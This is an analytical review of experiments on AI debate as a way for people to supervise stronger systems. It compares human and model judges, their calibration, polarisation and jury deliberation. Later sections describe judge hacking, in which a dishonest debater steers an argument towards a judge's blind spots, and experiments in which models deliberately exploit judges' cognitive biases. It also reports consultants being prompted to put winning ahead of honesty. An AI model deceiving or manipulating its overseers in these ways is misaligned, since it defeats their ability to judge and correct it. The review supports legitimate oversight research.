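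At the start of a session, the judge marked one claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In a consultancy, one copy of GPT-4o argued for a randomly assigned verdict over three rounds, and the judge had to write at least 50 characters of feedback in each round. In a debate, two copies argued for opposite verdicts, with one round each for opening arguments, rebuttals and closing arguments. After either format, the judge gave a second verdict and confidence rating and explained the decision. A session took about 11 minutes.

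The models could cite web pages that the researchers had found through Google, some accurate and some containing misinformation. GPT-4o had expanded the search results into longer passages. Judges saw only what the models cited and could not read the sources. The models had no profile of the human judges, so they could not plan arguments around a judge's premises as Kopecky's converting agents do.

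All 68 judges did the consultancies first, completing 448 usable sessions, an average of 6.6 each. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 completed another 448 sessions, an average of 8.8 each.

### Both groups improved and the gap stayed the same

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after the debates than after the consultancies, and sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate. The last row of this table is the accuracy after debate minus these differences.

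| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges | All judges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 64.2% | 62.0% | 63.2% | 2 points |
| After debate | 71.1% | 69.0% | 70.1% | 2 points |
| After consultancy | 55.9% | 64.3% | 60.0% | −8 points |

Mainstream judges gave 149 correct verdicts out of 232 before the debates and 165 after, while sceptics went from 134 to 149 out of 216. Accuracy rose by about seven points in both groups and the gap between them stayed at about two points, so there is no sign that biased assimilation drove the groups apart. But even if every verdict were independent, the margin of error on the final gap would be about plus or minus 8.5 points, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

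The starting gap was this small even though the researchers had looked for claims on which beliefs would matter. Some of the claims help explain why, because someone can be sure that the virus came from a laboratory and have no opinion about them. One was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus, and another was that flight has allowed bats to evolve protection against viruses.

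In Rahman and colleagues' main analysis, the 4.7 points are the difference between debate and consultancy for all sceptical judges, although the abstract describes them as a gain among sceptics "who initially misjudge claims". With about 220 verdicts under each protocol, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The 15.2-point difference for mainstream judges is much harder to attribute to chance.

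After consultancy, the mainstream judges were eight points behind the sceptics. Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate removes this disadvantage by exposing mainstream judges to competing evidence. They tested this with a regression comparing the two groups' odds of a correct verdict. The mainstream judges' odds were 0.70 times the sceptics' after consultancy and 1.10 times after debate. Neither figure differs significantly from 1, and the change between them isn't significant either (p = 0.13). The mainstream judges may have done badly in the consultancies by chance.

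### Confidence before and after

Judges are well *calibrated* if their confidence matches how often they are right. Of all the verdicts they give with 80% confidence, for example, about 80% should be correct. Rahman and colleagues grouped verdicts by confidence to check this, and also calculated a *Brier score*:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Each verdict's score is the squared difference between the judge's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A judge who is 90% confident scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, and a judge who always reports 50% scores 0.25 either way.

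Debate improved the average score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335 and left judges badly overconfident in the verdicts they felt surest about. Before either protocol, judges would have scored better by reporting 50% confidence in everything, and after debate they did only slightly better than that.

The Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration, but a rough calculation can separate them. A judge who is right 63.2% of the time and always reports 63.2% confidence scores 0.233. At 70.1%, the score is 0.210. The rise in accuracy alone would account for about 0.023 of the 0.041 improvement, and the rest came from confidence that better matched whether the verdicts were correct. After consultancy, reporting 60% confidence every time would have scored 0.240, far better than the judges' 0.335.

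If judges are well calibrated, their less confident verdicts are more likely to be wrong, so a developer supervising an AI can discard those verdicts and train only on the rest. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), an earlier study of reading comprehension, human judges were also better calibrated with debate than with consultancy, and debate was more accurate at every minimum confidence the researchers set. Those judges had little reason to hold prior beliefs about the texts, so the calibration benefit doesn't seem to depend on the subject being contested.

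### How much of the advantage is due to debate

Overall, judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. This ten-point difference is the main evidence for debate in the human study, but the order of the experiment weakens it. The people who judged the debates were the more thoughtful members of the original group, and they had already judged several consultancies. If the random assignment worked as intended, GPT-4o had argued for a falsehood in about half of those, so the judges had some experience of how convincing it could be when wrong.

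The starting Brier scores of 0.266 and 0.272 suggest that the returning judges knew no more about the claims than the full group had. But the researchers had selected them for how well they engaged with arguments, a skill that debate requires. Assigning people to the protocols at random would have avoided this problem. The seven-point gain within the debates doesn't depend on comparing the phases, though some of it might come from thinking about a claim for another ten minutes.

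Rahman and colleagues report that debate had an advantage of 4 to 10 per cent over consultancy across COVID-19 and climate change. The upper figure matches the human result on COVID-19. In the abstract they include the climate work in the study of human judges, but in an appendix they write that only AI judges assessed the climate claims. The claims came from Climate-Fever, a public collection, and 146 were true while 37 were false. A judge who called them all true would have been right 80 per cent of the time, so a high score on this set proves little unless it is well above 80 per cent.

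### AI judges with borrowed beliefs

In their second study, Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge. In some runs it received a *persona*, a profile of one of the human participants that listed the person's age, gender, education, income, religion, politics and yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. The debaters either saw the profile too and were told to use it to their advantage, or knew nothing about the judge. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model, also judged debates without a persona.

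| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters could not see | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters could see | 78.5% |

Every type of judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The difference was largest for Qwen, at 19 points, which implies that its accuracy with consultancy was about 52%, barely better than guessing. Qwen's result is more relevant to supervising stronger systems than GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o was also the debater and Qwen was the only AI judge weaker than the models it was judging. In further tests, consultants arguing for the wrong answer sharply reduced the accuracy of both judge models. Accuracy was more stable with debate, though GPT-4o's verdicts depended partly on whether the debater with the right answer spoke first.

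It is surprising that personas improved the model's accuracy, because many of the profiles came from people with false beliefs about the pandemic. A model that imitated those people faithfully should have been right about 70% of the time, as they were. Rahman and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced AI. But a long personal profile may change how carefully the model reads, whatever beliefs the profile contains. Testing profiles that contain no beliefs about COVID-19 would help to check this.

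The researchers gave GPT-4o the same claims and arguments that people had judged, to see how often its verdicts matched theirs. After consultancy, it agreed with the human verdict 52.2% of the time without a persona and 64.7% with one. After debate, it agreed 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one, so the persona did not help there.

The researchers compared these rates with the 50% agreement expected from random guessing, which is a low standard. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes will agree 58% of the time, because both are usually right. If one is right 78% of the time, they will agree about 61% of the time. After debate, the model with a persona therefore agreed with the people only about five percentage points more often than an equally accurate judge with unrelated mistakes might.

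When simulating sceptical judges, GPT-4o agreed with them after 70.4% of debates without their profiles, but only 64.8% with them. For mainstream judges, the profiles raised agreement slightly, from 65.5% to 67.2%. The simulated sceptics are poor evidence about real ones, especially about how they would respond to debaters who knew their views. Rahman and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

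### Consensus, effort and repeated judging

A critic could object that "accuracy" in this study means agreement with official science. The selection criteria partly answer this, because the researchers kept only claims with specific facts that reliable sources could verify, and tried to exclude those whose truth had changed since 2020. The starting scores also count against the simplest form of the objection. Sceptical judges began only two points behind mainstream judges, whereas they would have begun far behind if the answers had merely followed the mainstream camp's opinions.

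A more serious concern is that the debater with the accepted answer tended to have more and better sources. The researchers found accurate sources easily, but often had to search unreliable websites, or far down the results, for pages that supported the false side. This imbalance will usually help judges reach the truth, and it would be strange to remove it. But if the accepted answer to some question were wrong, the same protocol would probably lead judges towards it.

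GPT-4o might also not try hard to defend falsehoods, since its developers trained it to avoid misinformation. In the prompt for consultants, winning was "the primary objective, not absolute honesty", and the model was to consider why it must not concede. The results of consultancy suggest that it did try hard. People became less well calibrated after hearing a single adviser, and AI judges became much less accurate when the adviser was wrong.

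Still, the two sides argued somewhat differently. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash identify the persuasive strategies in each exchange. Before sceptical judges, consultants with the right answer cited conflicting evidence in 52% of cases and those with the wrong answer in 43%. Before mainstream judges, the figures were 56% and 48%. Consultants with the wrong answer relied more on encouraging the judge to think critically. They could have tried less hard or had less evidence to cite, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. In debates, the models cited conflicting evidence in 67% of cases before both groups of judges, so arguing against an opponent seems to have led them to cite it more often.

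Finally, each person judged several debates. Because some people judge better than others, nine verdicts from one person provide less information than one verdict from each of nine people. If the correctness of the same person's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.05, the 448 debates would provide about as much information as 320 independent ones. The researchers accounted for this by including a separate adjustment for each participant in their regressions, but they didn't do the same for each claim, so a few unusually easy or hard claims could have influenced the results.

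Adjusting for each person also does not account for learning. By the sixth or seventh debate, a judge may have noticed that one side keeps citing obscure websites, and may be judging the claim by that habit instead of by the arguments. Comparing each person's first debate with their later ones would show whether this happened. Carro and colleagues later avoided the problem by giving each person only one debate.

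## One protocol, many judges: the 2026 comparison of people and models

Carro and colleagues tested people and eight language models on debates from the same collection. They gathered verdicts from 507 people and more than 75,000 verdicts from the models, and grouped the judges by their prior beliefs about the topic. This design allows a comparison of people and models on the same questions, both in accuracy and in the gap between judge groups.

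### Ten unfamiliar topics

The questions concern ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and lab-grown embryo models. Each topic has one general pair of statements, one true and one false, and ten narrower pairs. For exascale computing, the general question is whether anyone has built a supercomputer that performs a billion billion calculations per second. In one of the narrower pairs, the true statement is that a machine called Frontier became the first public exascale computer in 2022. The false one is that Frontier became the first public *petascale* computer and allowed scientists to start thinking about exascale. A petascale computer is about a thousand times slower than an exascale one. Anyone who believes that exascale computers do not exist yet will tend to prefer the false statement.

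Each participant first chose between the two general statements, and this choice sorted participants into grounded and erroneous judges. They then chose between two narrower statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate and answered again. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had written the debates, in three rounds of up to 100 words each. They wrote each round simultaneously because some of the same researchers had found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) that judges favour the second speaker when debaters take turns. Neither debater knew what the judge believed.

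Before reading anything, people's answers to the narrower question fitted their general belief only 67% of the time. The researchers wrote the statements from sources such as NASA, and no outside expert checked them. Some are debatable. For example, the "true" general statement on bioprinting is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

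### How people's verdicts changed

| | Grounded judges | Erroneous judges | All judges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, 92 people | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.3% → 57.6% | 42 → 26 points |
| Consultancy, 80 people | 60.4% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 34.4% | 51.3% → 48.8% | 23 → 24 points |
| Debate, then a related question, 89 people | 73.2% → 70.7% | 31.3% → 47.9% | 50.6% → 58.4% | 42 → 23 points |

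In the first row, judges appear to converge on the truth, but only the overall rise in accuracy was statistically significant (p = .028 after correction for the number of tests). Neither group's rise was significant by itself, and the 16-point fall in the gap could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 19 points. Consultancy made people slightly less accurate and much more confident. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 in the debates.

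In the third row, people read a debate on one narrow question and then answered a different one on the same topic. Someone who learned from the debate on Frontier that exascale computers exist should do better on other questions about them. Final accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly above 50%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because accuracy was almost the same (57.6%) among people who answered the question they had read about. But the margin of error on that comparison is about 14 points either way, and the two questions may have differed in difficulty.

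### How much of the rise could be noise

The 92 people in the debate experiment started with an accuracy of 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Random changes of mind tend to raise the accuracy of such a group, because more of its members start out wrong than right. If all 92 had forgotten their first answer and guessed, their expected accuracy would have risen by 8.7 points, more than half of the rise observed in the experiment.

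Most people did not guess again, since 69 of the 92 kept their answer. Of the 38 who started right, 4 switched to the wrong answer. If those 4 switched at random, and people who started wrong were equally likely to, about 6 of the 54 who started wrong would have switched to the right answer, but 19 did. On this estimate, random switching accounts for about 2 of the 16 points.

The significance test still overstates the evidence for an effect. It assumes that, if debate had no effect, people would be equally likely to switch in either direction. But 54 people started out wrong and 38 right, so random switching would send 59% of switchers towards the truth. The chance of at least 19 of the 23 switchers going that way is then about 1.4%, compared with 0.13% if both directions were equally likely.

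Two other experiments provide better evidence. In these, 127 and 105 people read debates and gave a verdict before discussing it with others, and both groups began close to 50%. Adding them to the original 92 gives 324 people who answered the same question before and after a debate:

| | Grounded, 181 people | Erroneous, 143 people | All | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before debate | 64.6% | 28.0% | 48.5% | 37 points |
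| Right after debate | 70.2% | 44.1% | 58.6% | 26 points |
| Started right and switched away | 14 of 117 (12%) | 11 of 40 (28%) | 25 of 157 (16%) | |
| Started wrong and switched to the truth | 24 of 64 (38%) | 34 of 103 (33%) | 58 of 167 (35%) | |

Overall accuracy rose by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 5. If everyone had guessed, it would have risen by only 1.5 points. This is good evidence that the debates made people more accurate. The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker, because the 10-point difference in final accuracy between these people and the 80 in the consultancy experiment has a margin of error of about 12 points.

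The evidence on the gap is weaker still. Grounded judges were three times as likely to switch towards the truth as away from it, which random switching would not produce. Erroneous judges switched at similar rates in both directions, 33% and 28%. Their accuracy stayed below 50% even after rising by 16 points, and it rose mainly because so many of them had started wrong. A debate that merely unsettled them would have had much the same effect, so the narrower gap may not mean they recognised the better argument.

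These beliefs were also fairly weak. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, and someone who has just guessed that exascale computers do not exist has little reason to defend the guess. Rahman and colleagues' vaccine sceptics held firmer general views, but they judged claims that those views hardly affected. Neither experiment tested people who were firmly committed to a false answer to the question under debate.

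### Voting and discussion among people

To study voting, Carro and colleagues took 216 of the people who had read debates and afterwards sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after. Weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Accuracy rose significantly after the debate under both methods (p = .028), and weighted voting had the highest final accuracy of any protocol tested with people.

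Much of this is arithmetic, since a majority vote pushes accuracy further from 50% in either direction. If three people err independently and each improves from 45% to 58% accuracy, their majority improves from 43% to 62%. The 216 individuals improved by 13 points, so the majority's 19-point gain is about what one would expect, because voting lowered the starting figure and raised the final one. Weighting votes by confidence increased the number of correct groups only from 45 to 47 out of 72.

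Even after the debate, a group's accuracy depended heavily on who was in it. Groups in which two or three members held the true general belief were right 86% of the time after weighted voting, up from 72% before the debate. Groups in which most members held the false one were right 44% of the time, up from 19%.

Confidence also predicted accuracy for individuals. Across the debate and human deliberation experiments, 61% of all verdicts were correct. Among the 28% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85, accuracy was 75%.

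Discussion helped much less. After reading the debate, 127 people spent three to ten minutes in online chat rooms with one to three other judges and a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two language models, one assigned to each answer. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant. People did not polarise when they deliberated, but they became more confident without becoming noticeably more accurate.

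### Models with an assigned belief

The model judges already knew most of the answers. Without any instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before the debates and Gemini 3 Flash 93%. To create erroneous judges, Carro and colleagues therefore wrote the false general statement into the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that it receives before anything else. Grounded judges received the true statement. Each model judged about 200 debates in each role, with these results:

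| Judge | Grounded | Erroneous | All | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% | 78 → 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% | 70 → 94 points |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% | 72 → 68 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 52.5% → 53.8% | 93 → 92 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% | 93 → 80 points |

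Every model judged the same debates, so the differences come from the judges. GPT-5.2 polarised almost completely, which its overall accuracy alone would not reveal. Gemini 2.5 Pro converged on the truth, with significantly higher accuracy and a smaller gap, though its erroneous judges were still wrong four times out of five. GPT-4o also became significantly more accurate, and its gap shrank slightly.

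Neither of the changes that widened Claude's gap was significant in this experiment, but the same pattern appeared in all seven experiments with panels of judges, where each judge gave a verdict on the debate before hearing from the others. Grounded judges gained between 4 and 8 points, and erroneous judges lost between 2 and 13. Five of these experiments used only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and the other two mixed several models.

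Consultancy, by contrast, narrowed Claude's gap to 54 points without making Claude more accurate, because Claude partly deferred to the only adviser it heard. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would be right equally often with either prior belief, so the gap would be zero.

A preference for whichever argument comes first can shrink the gap in the same way. Carro and colleagues presented every debate in both orders, and the order strongly affected the verdicts of the small open models they tested. With the true general belief in its prompt, Google's Gemma-3-4B was right 95% of the time when the argument for the truth came first and 29% when it came second. Its gap fell from 66 to 45 points, but its accuracy also fell, from 44% to 40%. Qwen2.5-7B was similarly sensitive to order but still polarised, with its gap growing from 37 to 61 points as its accuracy dropped from 63% to 44%.

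### Deliberation among models

In the panel experiments, three or seven model judges read a debate, gave their verdicts and then exchanged arguments for three rounds. The judges with the true general belief outnumbered the others by one in half the panels, and were outnumbered by one in the rest. When all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and did not have to agree, the results were:

| | Before debate | After debate | After deliberation |
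|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded judges | 91.2% | 97.1% | 84.7% |
| Erroneous judges | 10.9% | 3.9% | 15.3% |
| All judges | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Gap | 80 points | 93 points | 69 points |

Deliberation more than reversed the debate's effect on the gap but hardly changed accuracy, because judges tended to conform to the majority. Judges who were in the minority after the debate switched answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. A judge who gave in to the other two could end up right or wrong, depending on which answer they held. The experiment had equal numbers of panels with right and wrong majorities, so the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out.

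The panels did slightly worse than this symmetry would suggest. Grounded judges in the minority gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while erroneous judges in the minority switched to it 18% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that falsehoods may be more persuasive under such conditions, or that the model commits more strongly to a false instruction than to a true one. The difference could also be due to chance.

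Judges conformed much more when the verdict had to be unanimous. Those in the minority switched 54% of the time, and the share of panels with the right answer fell from 49% to 44%. But Carro and colleagues counted the 4% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, which might account for most of this fall. Without deliberation, the accuracy of a simple majority vote rose from 50.5% to 53.8% after the debate, and that of a confidence-weighted vote from 52.5% to 55.3%. Neither rise was significant. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven did not reliably help under any protocol.

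Panels that mixed judges from five models, each given a demographic profile as well as a general belief, did better. Deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven identical judges. The mixed panels also reversed the pattern among minority judges. Those who were wrong adopted the right answer 28% of the time, while those who were right abandoned it only 11% of the time.

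The mixed panels may have done better because their judges were less likely to follow an assigned false belief, rather than because their viewpoints varied. As a result, even in panels where four of the seven judges had been given the false belief, 53% of verdicts were right after the debate. When most verdicts are right, conformity pulls more judges towards the truth than away from it. The experiment also changed the models and the profiles together, so it cannot show which one mattered. Profiles alone might have made judges less likely to follow the false belief, since they raised GPT-4o's accuracy in Rahman and colleagues' experiments.

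### Whether an assigned belief is a belief

The model results are evidence about polarisation only if a belief written into a prompt works like one a judge actually holds. In the system prompt, Carro and colleagues told the model to "respond authentically from this perspective". Before the verdict, they told it to rely only on its prior belief and the debate, to ignore its general knowledge, and to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that these instructions may conflict, and that some of the changes may reflect how each model resolved the conflict.

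Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% when the model had no assigned belief, but lowered it from 17% to 6% on the same questions when the prompt assigned it the false belief. The model could evidently recognise most of the right answers. A judge that only acted out its instructions would always be right with the true belief and always wrong with the false one, a gap of 100 points. GPT-5.2's gap after debate was 94 points.

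Three studies of other models have looked for signs of belief beyond the models' answers. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that an invisible ether carries light. They used a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Prompting made the model speak in character but barely changed how it represented the truth of the character's false beliefs. Even after the researchers trained the model on examples of a character's speech, it defended the character's false beliefs only 14% of the time when challenged, compared with 65% for the true ones. The probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, but the responses to challenges also suggest that the model largely did not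 adopt the characters' false beliefs.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the prompt of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. When the model went along with a false fact, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. It used the fact as its own knowledge in only 9% of answers to simple questions. Words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up strongly when the researchers translated its internal activity into vocabulary. They then trained the model on documents about ten thousand invented facts, putting the relevant fact in the prompt for each document. After training, that 9% share rose to 86% for facts the model had not seen in training, and the internal signs of disbelief largely disappeared.

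Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant test for debate in *Believe It or Not*. They wrote 20 prompts to convince Llama 3.3 70B of a false fact and kept the most effective one. With that prompt, the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code or making rough estimates, but often gave it up when a second model argued against it for four turns. Models that had instead learned the fact from tens of thousands of invented documents usually held on to it, unless it contradicted basic knowledge of the world, and sometimes tried to convince the second model of it.

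On this evidence, mistaken judges should have been easy to correct, yet debate made Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 more wrong. There are two likely reasons. Slocum and colleagues used only one opponent, who argued against the false fact, whereas a debate also has someone arguing for it. Carro and colleagues told their judges not to use general knowledge, which a model would need to recognize that an assigned belief is false.

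In another check, one person deliberated with two models. The gap between grounded and erroneous judges stayed between 27 and 32 points for people and between 62 and 66 for models. Models also differed from people in their confidence. In the panel experiments, models reported about 10 points more confidence in answers that fitted their assigned belief, but only 3.5 points more in correct answers. A developer who kept only an erroneous model judge's most confident verdicts would therefore tend to keep the wrong ones.

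The gaps in the models' verdicts are useful evidence about how an AI judge would behave if its developer wrote a mistaken assumption into its instructions, which could easily happen. They are poor evidence about people, or about models that learned a falsehood in training. Judges trained on invented documents, as in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, would be a better test of such models.

Carro and colleagues tried to instil beliefs in the small open models without stating them, by holding the models' internal activity close to a pattern associated with certain characters, such as a science sceptic who is afraid of flying. This mostly failed, as Llama and Qwen gave the intended false answer only 34% and 37% of the time.

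### Debaters who must keep to one line

Under an unusual rule, each debater had to base its arguments on the general statement on its side and could never assume the opposite one. Carro and colleagues feared that without this rule, two models trained to be truthful might drift towards the same position and disagree only in wording. In the debate on supersonic aircraft, one debater argues that the American ban restricted a real market, because Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replies that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist.

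This is much like fortifying in Kopecky's simulation, since each debater argues only from its own side's premises. The rule also excludes the most obvious convert argument, which would start from a mistaken judge's general belief and lead to the true answer. Debaters could still appeal to other things the judge might accept, such as the existence of Concorde, but they did not know which of these the judge accepted.

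In the simulation, a fortify argument moves only those who already accept its premises, and GPT-5.2 followed this pattern closely. Its grounded judges began with 27 wrong answers and corrected 26 of them. Its erroneous judges began with 33 right answers and abandoned 28 of them, but corrected only 6 of their 165 wrong ones. Each debater had mostly persuaded the judges who shared its general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's erroneous judges corrected about a fifth of their wrong answers, so they did not treat the premise as fixed in the same way.

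People only partly followed this pattern. Grounded people mostly switched towards the truth, as the simulation would predict. But a third of the erroneous people who started with a wrong answer also changed it, even though the argument for the truth contradicted their general belief. A person can abandon a weak premise after hearing about Concorde, whereas Kopecky's agents reconsider a premise only when an argument makes it impossible to keep all their opinions without contradiction.

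The rule may also have affected how well each side argued. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* reports that models persuade judges more often when they defend what they already believe, even though their arguments against their own beliefs were rated as better written in other comparisons. Claude Opus 4.5 probably knew most of the true answers, so the debater on the false side had to argue against what it knew in every round. Part of the truth's advantage may therefore have come from the debater's beliefs, and that part would disappear on a question where the debaters share the judge's mistake.

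## Debaters who play to the judge's biases and beliefs

Judges who make the same mistake agree. A debater who exploits a shared mistake can therefore narrow the gap between groups of judges while making them less accurate. A mistake that only some judges make causes them to disagree, but a vote can often correct it.

### When a jury corrects errors

Suppose three judges answer the same 100 questions and each gets 30 wrong. How often the majority is right depends on where their errors fall:

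| Where the errors fall | Majority right | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No two judges err on the same question | 100 | 10 |
| Each judge errs independently of the others | about 78 | about 37 |
| All three err on the same 30 questions | 70 | 100 |

The individual judges are equally accurate in every row, yet the jury that always agrees is the least accurate of the three.

Confirmation bias pushes each judge towards their own prior opinion, so judges with different false beliefs go wrong on different questions, while judges who share a false belief go wrong together. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, describe the bias as a challenge for *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems by people less capable than the systems, because evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. Some disagreement within a jury isn't enough to prevent such errors, because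 on a jury of two vaccine sceptics and one believer, any error the sceptics share wins the vote.

### Steering a debate towards a blind spot

Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debate is vulnerable when a judge makes systematic errors, because debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Researchers call this *judge hacking*.

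In protocols that break a large claim into smaller ones, a false conclusion must rest on at least one false smaller claim, but a dishonest debater can often choose which one. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of the false claims on which a debate might end, and always the same ones. A dishonest debater who didn't know which ones they were would convince the judge of a falsehood in about 1% of debates.

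Suppose the dishonest debater can predict the judge's answers and has 50 ways to break the argument down, each ending in a different false claim. If the judge's blind spots fall at random, there is about a 40% chance that the judge accepts at least one of those claims. With 300 ways, the chance is 95%. The judge accepts the false claim even if the honest debater points straight at it. Repeating the debate doesn't help, because the dishonest debater can use the same claim again. It would help if the judge's mistakes were random from one debate to the next.

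Voudouris proposes *debate-by-jury* as a partial remedy. Suppose three judges each have a blind spot covering 1% of false claims, unrelated to the others'. The debater then needs a false claim that at least two of them accept. About 0.03% of false claims meet that condition, so a debater with 300 ways of breaking the argument down would find one only about 9% of the time. If all three judges have the same blind spot, the chance is still 95%. Juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, as Voudouris puts it, but combining votes can amplify the error when jurors share a bias.

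Carro and colleagues summarise *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, a June 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, as arguing that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. The argument assumes that the dishonest debater can find these errors and that the honest debater can't steer the debate away from them. But an honest debater who knows about an error might choose another line of argument, if there is one. Jurors also have to differ in the errors they make, since jurors of different ages and politics may all prefer a confident speaker.

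The mixed panels in the 2026 comparison of people and models offer limited support for diverse juries, because the debaters did not know the judges' beliefs or try to exploit a particular panel. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), in which UK AISI researchers set out how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, lists systematic human error among its open problems. The institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses how a stronger protocol might partly offset such errors, and identifies design choices such as whether to use counterarguments, when to consult people and how to train the judges.

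### A test with detective stories

In October 2026, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University reported an experiment on whether ordinary readers have blind spots that a debater could exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used four short detective stories, including one about a stolen diamond necklace and one about a quarterback who vanishes before a big game. One language model accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent person whom readers on a puzzle website had suspected most. The judges had not read the story, and both models had to keep to its facts.

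Each story had one neutral debate and 16 debates in which one side presented its case in a way designed to exploit a bias. There were four types of bias:

- *anchoring*, or staying too close to whatever one heard first;
- a preference for longer answers;
- a failure to notice logical fallacies;
- a tendency to trust technical language.

The altered presentation appeared equally often on the culprit's side and the innocent suspect's side, which let the researchers separate its effect from the effect of being right.

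The researchers recruited people through Prolific, gave each person one debate and paid a 50-cent bonus for choosing the right side. Among the 369 people in the analysis, the altered presentation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. If a neutral debate would split the judges evenly, the side with the altered presentation would win about 59% of verdicts.

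The estimates for the four types ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. No single type had a statistically significant effect, and the study had too few people per type to tell whether one worked better than another. The evidence therefore supports an effect of these presentations taken together.

The way the researchers chose the debates probably made the effect larger. Before showing a debate to people, they tested it on six language models. They kept an altered version only if at least one model moved towards the side using it and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new one. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to presentations that had already swayed a model judge, and an average attempt to exploit these biases might have a smaller effect. But a developer who rewards debaters for winning also selects for whatever sways the judge, so the filter may resemble training fairly well.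 Liu and colleagues told their models which strategies to use and did not test whether models would learn them unprompted.

A more important limitation for AI debate is that the opponent never responded to the revised arguments. When Liu and colleagues altered one side's turns, they kept the other side's turns from the neutral debate, so the opponent couldn't name a fallacy or complain that a technical term added nothing. They conclude that presentation can influence judges even when the other side has an opportunity to respond. But the case for debate is that an opponent will answer such tricks, and their experiment is better evidence about tricks that go unanswered.

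There were also no debates in which both sides' presentation was altered. Two copies of the same model, trained the same way, would presumably learn the same tricks. The effects of these tricks might cancel out, or the judge might pay more attention to presentation and less to evidence.

### Noticing the bias, and who spoke first

After giving a verdict, participants said whether they had noticed a bias and on which side. Only 30% correctly identified the side with the altered presentation, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Warning judges might therefore help, but the causation could also run the other way, since someone who has just rejected a side's case may be more willing to call that side biased.

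Speaking order seemed to matter more than any of the altered presentations. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the order never changed within a story. That side went first in two stories and second in two others, so the first two may just have been easier.

The two figures average about 52%, barely better than guessing. Readers learned little from these debates about who was guilty, which is unsurprising when the other option was the most suspicious innocent person in the story. People with so little evidence may be unusually easy to sway, and presentation might matter less in a debate with more decisive evidence.

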